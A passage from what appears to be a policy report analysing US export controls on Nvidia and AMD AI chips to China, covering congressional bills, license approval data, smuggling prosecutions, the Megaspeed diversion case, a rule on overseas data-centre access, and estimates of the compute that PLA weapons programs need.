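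China's official position is therefore that armies should use AI with restraint, which a government can support while still buying chips for its weapons programs. The American government also calls its own military use of AI responsible while trying to speed it up. Beijing's statements help predict how it will react to new controls, but they are weak evidence of what the PLA is doing.

### Doubts about how much the chips matter for weapons

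Some analysts doubt that data-center chips matter much to weapons. They argue that a drone or missile can't carry a data center, so it runs its software on small, cheap chips that China can easily make or buy. Data-center chips help earlier, when engineers train the software. But training a program to recognize tanks in photographs takes a tiny fraction of the compute that a leading language model needs, and China already has enough for many such programs. An army may also lack good data from real battles, realistic tests, or officers who trust the software, and more chips wouldn't fix any of these problems.

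Huang has used a version of this argument. He told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, and that China had plenty of computing capacity without them. This argument and his case for sales weaken each other. If the risk of a cutoff deters the military from depending on Nvidia, it should also deter Chinese companies, at least to some extent, and then the sales will not keep them on American technology for long. The two arguments don't contradict each other outright, because a company can take risks that an army can't.

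In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare and argued that technologies with many uses affect armies broadly, slowly and often indirectly, through the wider economy. If they are right, one shipment of chips is unlikely to change a military balance soon, which is a reason for patience. But they also argued that such technologies favor armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. People who want to restrict chips could cite this in support of slowing China's whole AI sector, so the paper does not clearly favor either side.

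The doubts are most convincing for small, specialized programs such as target recognition, and least convincing for work that needs large models or many copies of them, such as finding flaws in an enemy's computer networks or reading through masses of intercepted messages. Mast's list of military uses included cyber operations and intelligence as well as autonomous weapons, so the doubts weaken only part of his case.

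### Why Rudd's sentence does not settle the argument

Rudd's sentence about Chinese weapons describes an aim and recommends no policy, so people with very different policies could accept it.

Of the parties discussed here, only Beijing would be likely to object to Rudd's warning. Mast would treat it as another reason to stop the sales. Huang could accept most of it. He told the Banking Committee that China, "along with every other global power," wants the most sophisticated AI chips, though he did not say what for. A supporter of sales can agree that China wants the best chips for weapons and answer that it should get only older ones, with conditions that keep them from the army. Someone who doubts the chips' military value can also accept the warning, because armies often want things that turn out not to help them much.

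### The bills in Congress

The sponsors of the main chip bills are trying to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A chip bill that might never get its own vote can become law this way. By October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

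Mast's committee approved his bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. The committee's version set two thresholds of chip power. Exporters would need a license to sell chips above the lower threshold, and could not sell chips above the higher one to China or other "countries of concern". Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the higher threshold would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least two years.

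The version that congressional leaders were preparing to add to the defense bill in December is somewhat weaker on this point. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

The bill would set security conditions on H200 sales to China rather than ban them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says it "codifies important national security requirements" from the Commerce Department's H200 rule. When Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security, the committee rejected it along party lines. Mast objected that the amendment would disregard the bill's security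 conditions. Meeks had introduced a separate bill in December 2025 to ban H200 sales outright, but the committee had not taken it up by the January vote. So Republicans who personally opposed the sales voted for a bill that would slow them and let Congress review them.

Congress's power to block licenses may also be weaker than it looks. A president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Mast modeled his bill on the review of arms sales. In 2019, Trump vetoed three such resolutions on weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. If the final text still relies on joint resolutions, Congress will probably block few licenses that a president wants to grant. The ban on Blackwell sales matters more because it would not need a further vote.

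The Chip Security Act deals with diversion. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. Cotton's bill would require a way to track the location of advanced chips and would make exporters tell the government if they learn of diversion or tampering. Mast's committee approved a similar version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to Faisal, the December text would allow inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

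Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders in September to keep Cotton's bill out of the defense bill. They argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American products if they thought the US government controlled those products. Buyers might well worry about this, but at the end of November Nvidia announced it would require companies abroad that rent out its chips to install its own tracking software, which makes it harder to argue that customers will not accept tracking.

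The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Its sponsors include Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Schumer. The bill would give allied countries 150 days to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own license requirements to their companies. The Dutch government objects on behalf of ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Negotiators have softened one part of the bill, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

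The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control the use of American chips over the internet. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia does not import anything, so ordinary export licensing may not cover the rental. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, brought the bill to the House floor on 12 January, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the House passed it by 369 to 22. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act headed for the defense bill also covers remote access, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

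Members also want better information. At its January meeting, Mast's committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill by James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, to require an annual report on China's AI capabilities. The bill is the least controversial of the proposals and possibly one of the more useful, since Rudd and Warren exchanged so little public evidence.

The scandal around Huang helped all of these efforts. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said on 12 November he saw "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.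 Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defense bill.

None of the three had become law by 4 December, when congressional leaders were still preparing to release the text. If the bills drop out again, as the GAIN AI Act did in 2025, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Warren and Schumer are likely to ask for more than an 18-month ban on Blackwell chips.

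### Four disputes about facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of trade, but much of it is about four questions of fact.

People disagree about how China gets its chips. If smugglers and overseas data centers already meet the demand, licensed sales matter less. People also disagree about what the PLA does with the chips, how much compute that takes, and whether license conditions can keep chips sold to a civilian company away from the military. Finally, they disagree about whether sales hold Huawei back or just give China more compute, and whether those sales leave American buyers waiting.

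## How China has sought American AI chips

When Rudd wrote that China was "aggressively seeking to acquire" advanced AI chips, outsiders could check his claim against little besides smuggling prosecutions and press reports. They got much better evidence on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast released export license data that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential.

Figures for chips requested or approved are a poor guide to how many China has, because a legal sale takes several decisions. Nvidia or AMD applies to BIS for a license, Beijing decides whether the chips may enter the country, and the seller still has to ship them. The number of chips has fallen sharply between request and delivery.

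### Requests and approvals

From December 2025 through May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) cites a BIS summary dated 11 May that lists 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved, or about 26%.

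The 3.4 million figure measures what sellers requested, so it may overstate what Chinese companies were ready to buy. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS had not yet published its new rule, so Nvidia had good reason to request a high number. BIS later approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent.

But the requests can't be entirely made up. Exporters need the buyer's cooperation to meet the January rule's conditions, and a buyer with no interest could decline to help. Even if only a third of the requests reflected real demand, Chinese companies wanted more than a million chips.

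EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the larger approvals by buyer, including subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Main business | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Messaging, games, cloud | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | Video apps, AI | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Video apps | 75,000 |
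| Baidu | Search, AI | 43,000 |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 |

These seven companies account for about 65% of the approvals. The number 75,000 recurs, which suggests that BIS capped how many chips each seller could send to each buyer. Tencent and ByteDance each got twice that number because BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for the company and 75,000 AMD chips for a subsidiary.

The committee drew attention to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says are tied to China's military. Being listed does not by itself ban exports to a company. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China were shipped" to listed companies, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is right for approvals, since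 the four companies' 272,000 chips are 31% of the total, but the records don't show that those chips were shipped. The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

The committee also said that Nvidia's applications named possible fronts for chip smuggling. It pointed to Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, which appear on several applications, and said public reports had raised questions about diversion risks at these firms. Those questions are a reason for BIS to look closely at the firms, but they are much weaker than evidence that any of them smuggled chips. A separate investigation, described in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, found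 that two approved buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses, and alleged that they had ties to sanctioned suppliers of the Chinese military.

Nvidia answered that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in its January rule. Neither reply explains why BIS trusted particular buyers, and the released tables record the decisions but little of the reasoning behind them.

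### What arrived

BIS marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped" in the committee's records. As of 11 May, that appeared accurate to people outside the trade. Reuters reported in May that the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy H200s, but that none had received any.

On 14 July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler gave Mast's committee the first official account of deliveries. He testified that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and that he also called the quantity "trivial". Kessler was defending the licenses to hostile lawmakers, so he had an interest in making the trade sound small,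 but nobody has produced evidence that he was wrong.

BIS was still approving buyers that summer. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported new approvals for a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies. The total is therefore probably higher now than the 879,868 in the May summary.

Larger deliveries began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported shipments to ByteDance and Tencent. Reuters later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

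Nvidia's own accounts are the best evidence of the scale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-center products from its Hopper generation in its third quarter, which ended in late October. Nvidia did not say how many chips that was, but court documents found by The Wire China allow a rough estimate. They describe a $55.6 million order in early 2025 for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or about $23,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 100,000 chips.

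The true number could easily be a third lower, since prices may have risen and some of the revenue may have come from other parts. Even the higher estimate is about 12% of what BIS had approved by May and 3% of what sellers had requested. But it is far more than "trivial", so Kessler's description was out of date within weeks.

Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China, the company told Reuters. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that its forecasts no longer included licensed Hopper sales there. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* that Kress had taken over on 12 November, when Jensen Huang resigned amid the scandal over Alice Huang. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

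Nvidia hasn't said exactly when its last shipment to China left or whether Huang's departure had anything to do with the end of sales. The scandal may have ended them, since the timing fits and a board under investigation would want to avoid shipping more chips to China. But Nvidia also had less to lose by stopping than the 3.4 million figure suggests, because it had been selling under limits in both countries and paying a 25% tariff. AMD said only that it complies with export control law and did not disclose how many MI325Xs, if any, it had delivered.

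### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government is one reason so few of the approved chips arrived. It has required import licenses for H200s and decided on them case by case. James said the US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. This fits reports that companies had received about 10,000 chips each, when BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for each of the largest buyers.

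Beijing seems mainly to want to protect the market for China's own chipmakers. It also has reason to worry about a cutoff, and that worry looked sensible when Nvidia decided to stop after one quarter of substantial sales.

This makes "aggressively" an awkward word for what China as a whole has been doing. Chinese companies appear to want American chips very badly, but their government has been slow to let some in and has kept out many that the United States was prepared to sell. If Beijing thought it urgently needed H200s for weapons, it would be strange to leave most of the licensed supply outside the country.

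Rudd's claim could be true even though Beijing restricts chip imports. The PLA might need only a few thousand good chips, which Beijing could supply while rationing everyone else. The government also knows from import licenses which companies have the chips, which would help if it wanted the army to use them. The H200 is an older chip, so Beijing may be indifferent to it but eager for Blackwells, which Washington won't license. However, there is no public evidence that Beijing has managed imports with the army in mind.

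Beijing's limits were already public when Warren released the answers. Even in February, a careful version of Rudd's sentence would have said that Chinese companies were trying hard to get the chips while their government held them back. He may have meant only the military's buyers, who would be unlikely to appear in license applications. If so, the committee's figures can neither confirm nor refute his claim.

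### Smuggling

The word "aggressively" best describes the smugglers. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, including the seizure of smuggled H200s. Trump announced the same day that he would allow sales of the chip to China. Warren took the phrase "integral to modern military applications" from the Gatekeeper case.

Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and received $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025), which summarizes the department's statement. At $23,000 a chip, $160 million is about 7,000 chips.

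The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said the operation had seized more than $50 million in advanced chips bound for "China and other restricted locations". MLex's summary gives roughly the same total but includes cash in it.

Two other businessmen were in custody by the time of the announcement. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) identified them as Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export control law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, alleging that each had worked with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong. Hsu had pleaded guilty, but the charges against Yuan and Gong were still unproven when the department announced them.

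The court documents that The Wire China examined show how ordinary a smuggler's order can look. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global. Two days later Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold eight chips. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards, or 256 chips. To the seller, Hao Global was a Texas company buying hardware in the United States, which required no export license.

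It is harder to establish who the chips were for. The Wire China found regulatory filings in which one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to questions, and Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English site went offline after the reporters got in touch. A money trail can show that somebody in China was willing to pay, but not whether the chips were for a weapons laboratory, an AI startup or a dealer who planned to resell them.

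The 7,000 chips in the case are less than 1% of the number BIS approved by May, and perhaps 7% of the number Nvidia sold legally in a single quarter. But prosecutors can count only the smuggling they discover, so the Gatekeeper figures are a minimum for one network over eight months. Reuters has also reported that some known smuggling of Nvidia chips to China went unpunished.

Smuggling is stronger evidence of demand than a license application, because an exporter only has to file paperwork to apply, while a smuggler risks prison and needs a customer who will pay enough to justify the risk. Hsu's business depended on H200s being nearly impossible to buy legally in China. Once licensed H200s became available, a smuggler would do better to carry Blackwells, so the January rule may have changed which chips people smuggle more than how many.

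### Using chips outside China

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, train a model on them and download it. This avoids both Beijing's import licenses and American export licenses for China.

Representative Mike Lawler told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies seem to have valued the option. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad. Beijing's import policy gives them another reason to rent there, since it pushes them to keep most of the H200s they are licensed to buy outside the mainland.

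Chinese companies can also own chips abroad through foreign subsidiaries. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips, including Blackwells, to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the subsidiary is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an enforcement gap of about 18 months might have let Chinese firms buy Blackwells without licenses. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

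If the officials were right, Chinese subsidiaries that bought Blackwells without a license broke the law. Otherwise, Chinese companies may have legally obtained some of the best American chips while Washington was arguing about whether to allow the older H200. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, asked Kessler why the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without licenses should report their own violations, which Huizenga called talking in "a frickin' circle".

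His irritation was fair, because a company risks punishment if it reports itself and can keep its chips by staying quiet, unless BIS has another way to find them. Nobody has published a count of the Blackwells that Chinese subsidiaries hold. That number may matter more than the H200 figures, since Blackwells are much faster.

### Megaspeed

In the most prominent diversion case, American authorities suspect Megaspeed of sending advanced chips to Chinese companies in violation of export controls. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. It was the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer until 2023.

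Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it told the Associated Press that it runs a lawful business and that press claims about it "are not supported by verifiable evidence" (Associated Press, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). It has hired outside lawyers to investigate and says it cooperated with BIS inspections.

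Singapore's corporate records show that Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. If all of that had gone into chips at $23,000 each, which is very unlikely, the company would have had about 130,000 chips. That is the same order of magnitude as all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the third quarter.

Much of the hardware went to Malaysia. Chuah (2026), in *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, reported that Megaspeed's affiliate there, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry said Speedmatrix imports servers and chips for its own use in rented Malaysian data centers. The ministry described its visits to those sites as routine checks and denied clearing the company, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed,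 checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

Press accounts often conflate two possibilities. Megaspeed may have diverted chips to China, or it may have left them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers. The Associated Press describes such rentals as part of Megaspeed's business, and the controls did not clearly forbid them at the time. Both would give Chinese companies American computing power, but only diversion would put the chips themselves within Beijing's reach.

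Investigators have not publicly settled the question. Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its authorities questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and withheld her passport. They suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found too little evidence that she had committed a crime. The U.S. Commerce Department says it began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

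BIS did not restrict other companies' sales to Megaspeed for another 17 months. The Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the next day that Singapore would continue its own investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

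Trump's remark is more informative than most of the allegations, since it suggests that trade talks may have kept American officials from enforcing their own controls. If so, the amount of compute China gets abroad depends partly on how willing Washington is to enforce those controls at the time. In June, Reuters had reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department was holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List for a similar reason.

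### The November rule on indirect access

The administration moved against overseas data centers four days after Huang resigned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from evading the controls by using computers in third countries. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Coming after Bessent's criticism of Commerce, that statement suggests that Treasury had prevailed in the dispute.

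*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The license requirement also applies if the companies are based elsewhere but their ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

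BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance, the measure it used in January, and sets the threshold at 12 million across all the chips such customers use. That is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A Chinese startup could still rent a few hundred chips to run a model for its customers, but a large training run would need a license.

The rule also covers data centers that link their machines to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a big cluster among connected buildings. But unconnected data centers apparently count separately. A Chinese company might rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated providers and stay under the threshold at every site. This would work poorly for training one large model but much better for inference, which a company can divide among many small groups of chips.

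The license requirement also applies if the use of the chips changes later. A data center in Thailand that bought chips for local customers, for example, would need a license to start renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company. This closes a gap, but much still depends on what the seller or operator knows about its customers, and a determined customer can set up a company whose name doesn't reveal who is behind it.

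The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt, provided the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore can therefore receive the chips without a license, while a local competitor in the same city cannot.

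Morrison Foerster expects arguments over how the rule treats the past, and calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements for Chinese customers "contestable". The firm advises companies that might have to defend such arrangements, but its objection is still important because if renting chips to Chinese customers was lawful before November, most of the compute they obtained that way was not diverted, even though Congress disliked the practice. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

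## What China's military does with AI chips

A missile can't carry an H200, so the chip can help a weapon only indirectly, either while engineers are developing the weapon or from a headquarters well behind the fighting. Rudd did not describe either use in his answer to Warren. Some of this work needs about 100,000 times as much compute as the rest, so it matters a great deal which kind the PLA is doing.

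### Where compute enters a weapon program

Suppose the PLA wants a drone that can find American warships. Its engineers first gather satellite and aerial pictures of ships, and people label them. This work is slow but needs little compute.

The engineers then train a recognition model. A chip runs a picture through the model, compares the answer with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly and moves on to the next picture. It may repeat this billions of times. Data-center chips save a lot of time, especially because the engineers will probably train many versions before one works well enough.

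China's military can train a guidance model in a simulator. The model flies thousands of simulated missions, and the training program reinforces the choices that brought it closer to the target. Much of the compute may go into simulating the flights rather than training the model.

Engineers can also use simulation to test the drone's body without building it, calculating how air flows around a wing, how a frame bends under load or how strongly a surface reflects radar. Armies ran such simulations long before modern AI, so an AI chip can contribute to a weapon that contains no AI. These calculations often need greater numerical precision than AI models do, and AI chips run more slowly at that precision.

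Language models are more useful at headquarters, where they could translate intercepted messages, summarize reports or draft plans. Training a general language model takes far more compute than anything described so far. But the PLA can download a model that a civilian company has already trained, and then it needs chips only to adapt and run it.

Finally, the engineers shrink the recognition model, for example by storing its internal numbers with fewer digits, and load it onto a small battery-powered chip in the drone. If the model needs 100 billion operations to examine a picture and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the chip must perform 3 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of what an H200 can do. American rules on the H200 do not apply to chips this small.

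### How many chips a program needs

An H200's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so we assume that an H200 achieves 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Training the drone's recognition model on a picture takes roughly three times as many operations as processing one in use, or about 300 billion. If the engineers train it on ten million pictures, using each about 330 times, the total is 10²¹ operations. One H200 would finish in about 29 days. Many useful recognition models need much less training.

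A large general model might need 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 times as many, so a developer would need 100,000 H200s to train it in the same 29 days.

| H200s | Narrow recognition model (10²¹ operations) | Large general model (10²⁶ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 days | 7,900 years |
| 16 | 2 days | 500 years |
| 10,000 | minutes, in theory | 290 days |
| 100,000 | seconds, in theory | 29 days |

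A PLA laboratory asked for 16 chips of this speed in May 2025. Several big Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia sold roughly 100,000 to China under license in its third quarter.

If American controls stopped all but 100 of 100,000 chips, the PLA could still use those 100 to train a hundred recognition models in a month, or to make a hundred attempts at training one. Training the general model on them would take 79 years. Limits on the number of chips therefore constrain general models far more than narrow weapon software. If "AI-enhanced weapons" means drones and missiles that recognize their targets, controls might make their development slower and more expensive but can't stop it, and the PLA could probably train the recognition models on Chinese chips anyway.

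Some military uses fall between these extremes. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base model for its R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months. An army training its own model of that size would therefore need thousands of chips, not 100,000.

Running a model at large scale can also take hundreds of chips. A model with 70 billion internal numbers performs about 140 billion operations for each word fragment it reads. If an intelligence service gave it 100 million messages a day, each 500 fragments long, it would need about 200 H200s running continuously. Alan Hao Hsu's smuggling network alone dealt in perhaps 7,000 chips, so controls would have to be very tight to keep an intelligence service from getting 200.

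### What the PLA has asked for

The PLA advertises some of what it wants to buy, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024. The three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. They used keywords and a language model to find AI-related requests, then read a large subset themselves.

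They found that the PLA had asked for help with a wide range of tasks, including software to recognize submarines from sonar, improve how torpedoes home in on targets and help missiles tell a target from the background. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that could collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and swap faces in videos.

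Many of these requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was mostly experimenting. They found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had produced anything the PLA adopted. Outsiders will find it hard to check the team's interpretation because the notices are no longer online and the team left out citations to them due to their sensitivity.

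Most of the targeting requests seem to be for narrow models. Training software to recognize a submarine by its sound probably takes much closer to 10²¹ operations than to 10²⁶. The undersea work may need more in total, since some requests for ocean data projects also asked for storage and compute. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser chip controls would make it easier for the PLA to build and use such systems. This is plausible for the large language models that some requests specified, but less convincing for sonar software, which the PLA could train on a few chips of almost any make.

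CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in the same two years. An award is better evidence than a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier and agreed to pay. But the supplier might still fail to deliver, and a contract for AI software doesn't show whose chips trained the software.

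The PLA prominently displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at Beijing's military parade in September 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The parade is evidence that these machines exist, but it doesn't show whether they work as advertised or which chips helped to develop them.

### Requests for American chips by name

Two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, looked specifically for American technology. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Only some of the chips were under export controls.

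In one example, a laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run two Chinese language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba, for research on "electromagnetic-characterization modeling" and its infrared equivalent. This probably means predicting how objects look to radar and heat sensors, which would help someone design a stealthy aircraft or a missile that can find one. The request is about as close to Rudd's claim as the public record gets, since it involves a military buyer, a named American chip and a plausible link to weapons. But it doesn't show whether the laboratory got the chips.

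In July 2025 another PLA buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which McFaul and Bresnick think could be useful for modeling weapons, though the description is vague enough to fit many other uses. A July 2024 request was for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, published a larger study in June 2026. John Costello's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* draws on more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 through 2025, of which more than 540 name a chip model. Costello found the A100 in 177 records, its slower variant the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

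Those figures count records rather than chips, and a record may cover one chip or hundreds. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when Nvidia could still sell the chip to many Chinese customers. The A800 records are from the year or so when that chip was legal to sell in China, though not to blacklisted institutions. The H100 and H800 records are stronger evidence because they continue after the October 2023 rules.

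The buyers include almost every branch of the PLA. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) mentions units that simulate nuclear explosions, plan war games and carry out cyberattacks. In January 2024 a cyber unit in Beijing wanted four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Guessing passwords requires a huge number of simple calculations, which the chips would do well, and the unit could use them for this without training an AI model.

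The largest contract, for about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 linked servers. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution on the US Entity List since 2015. If each server held eight chips as fast as H200s, which the price makes unlikely, the cluster would need about two years to train the large general model in the example above, but less than a month to train something like DeepSeek's V3. So at least one military institution was buying far more compute than recognizing ships requires.

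WireScreen's title claims more than its evidence shows. The Wire China noted that the records do not establish whether controlled chips reached the military, and the *Times* likewise noted that they do not establish final delivery. Costello nevertheless told the *Times* that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. An award notice can't establish that for any particular contract. Still, suppliers had agreed to deliver the chips on the military's terms, and it would be strange for the PLA to keep making such agreements for six years if nothing ever arrived.

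Some orders failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, part of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to advertise some requests again after the controls of 2022 and 2023. Costello thinks the military took about a year to adapt, by lowering its technical requirements and using shell companies and other new suppliers. The controls therefore slowed the PLA, but his evidence doesn't show which projects they delayed.

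### Purchases and rentals

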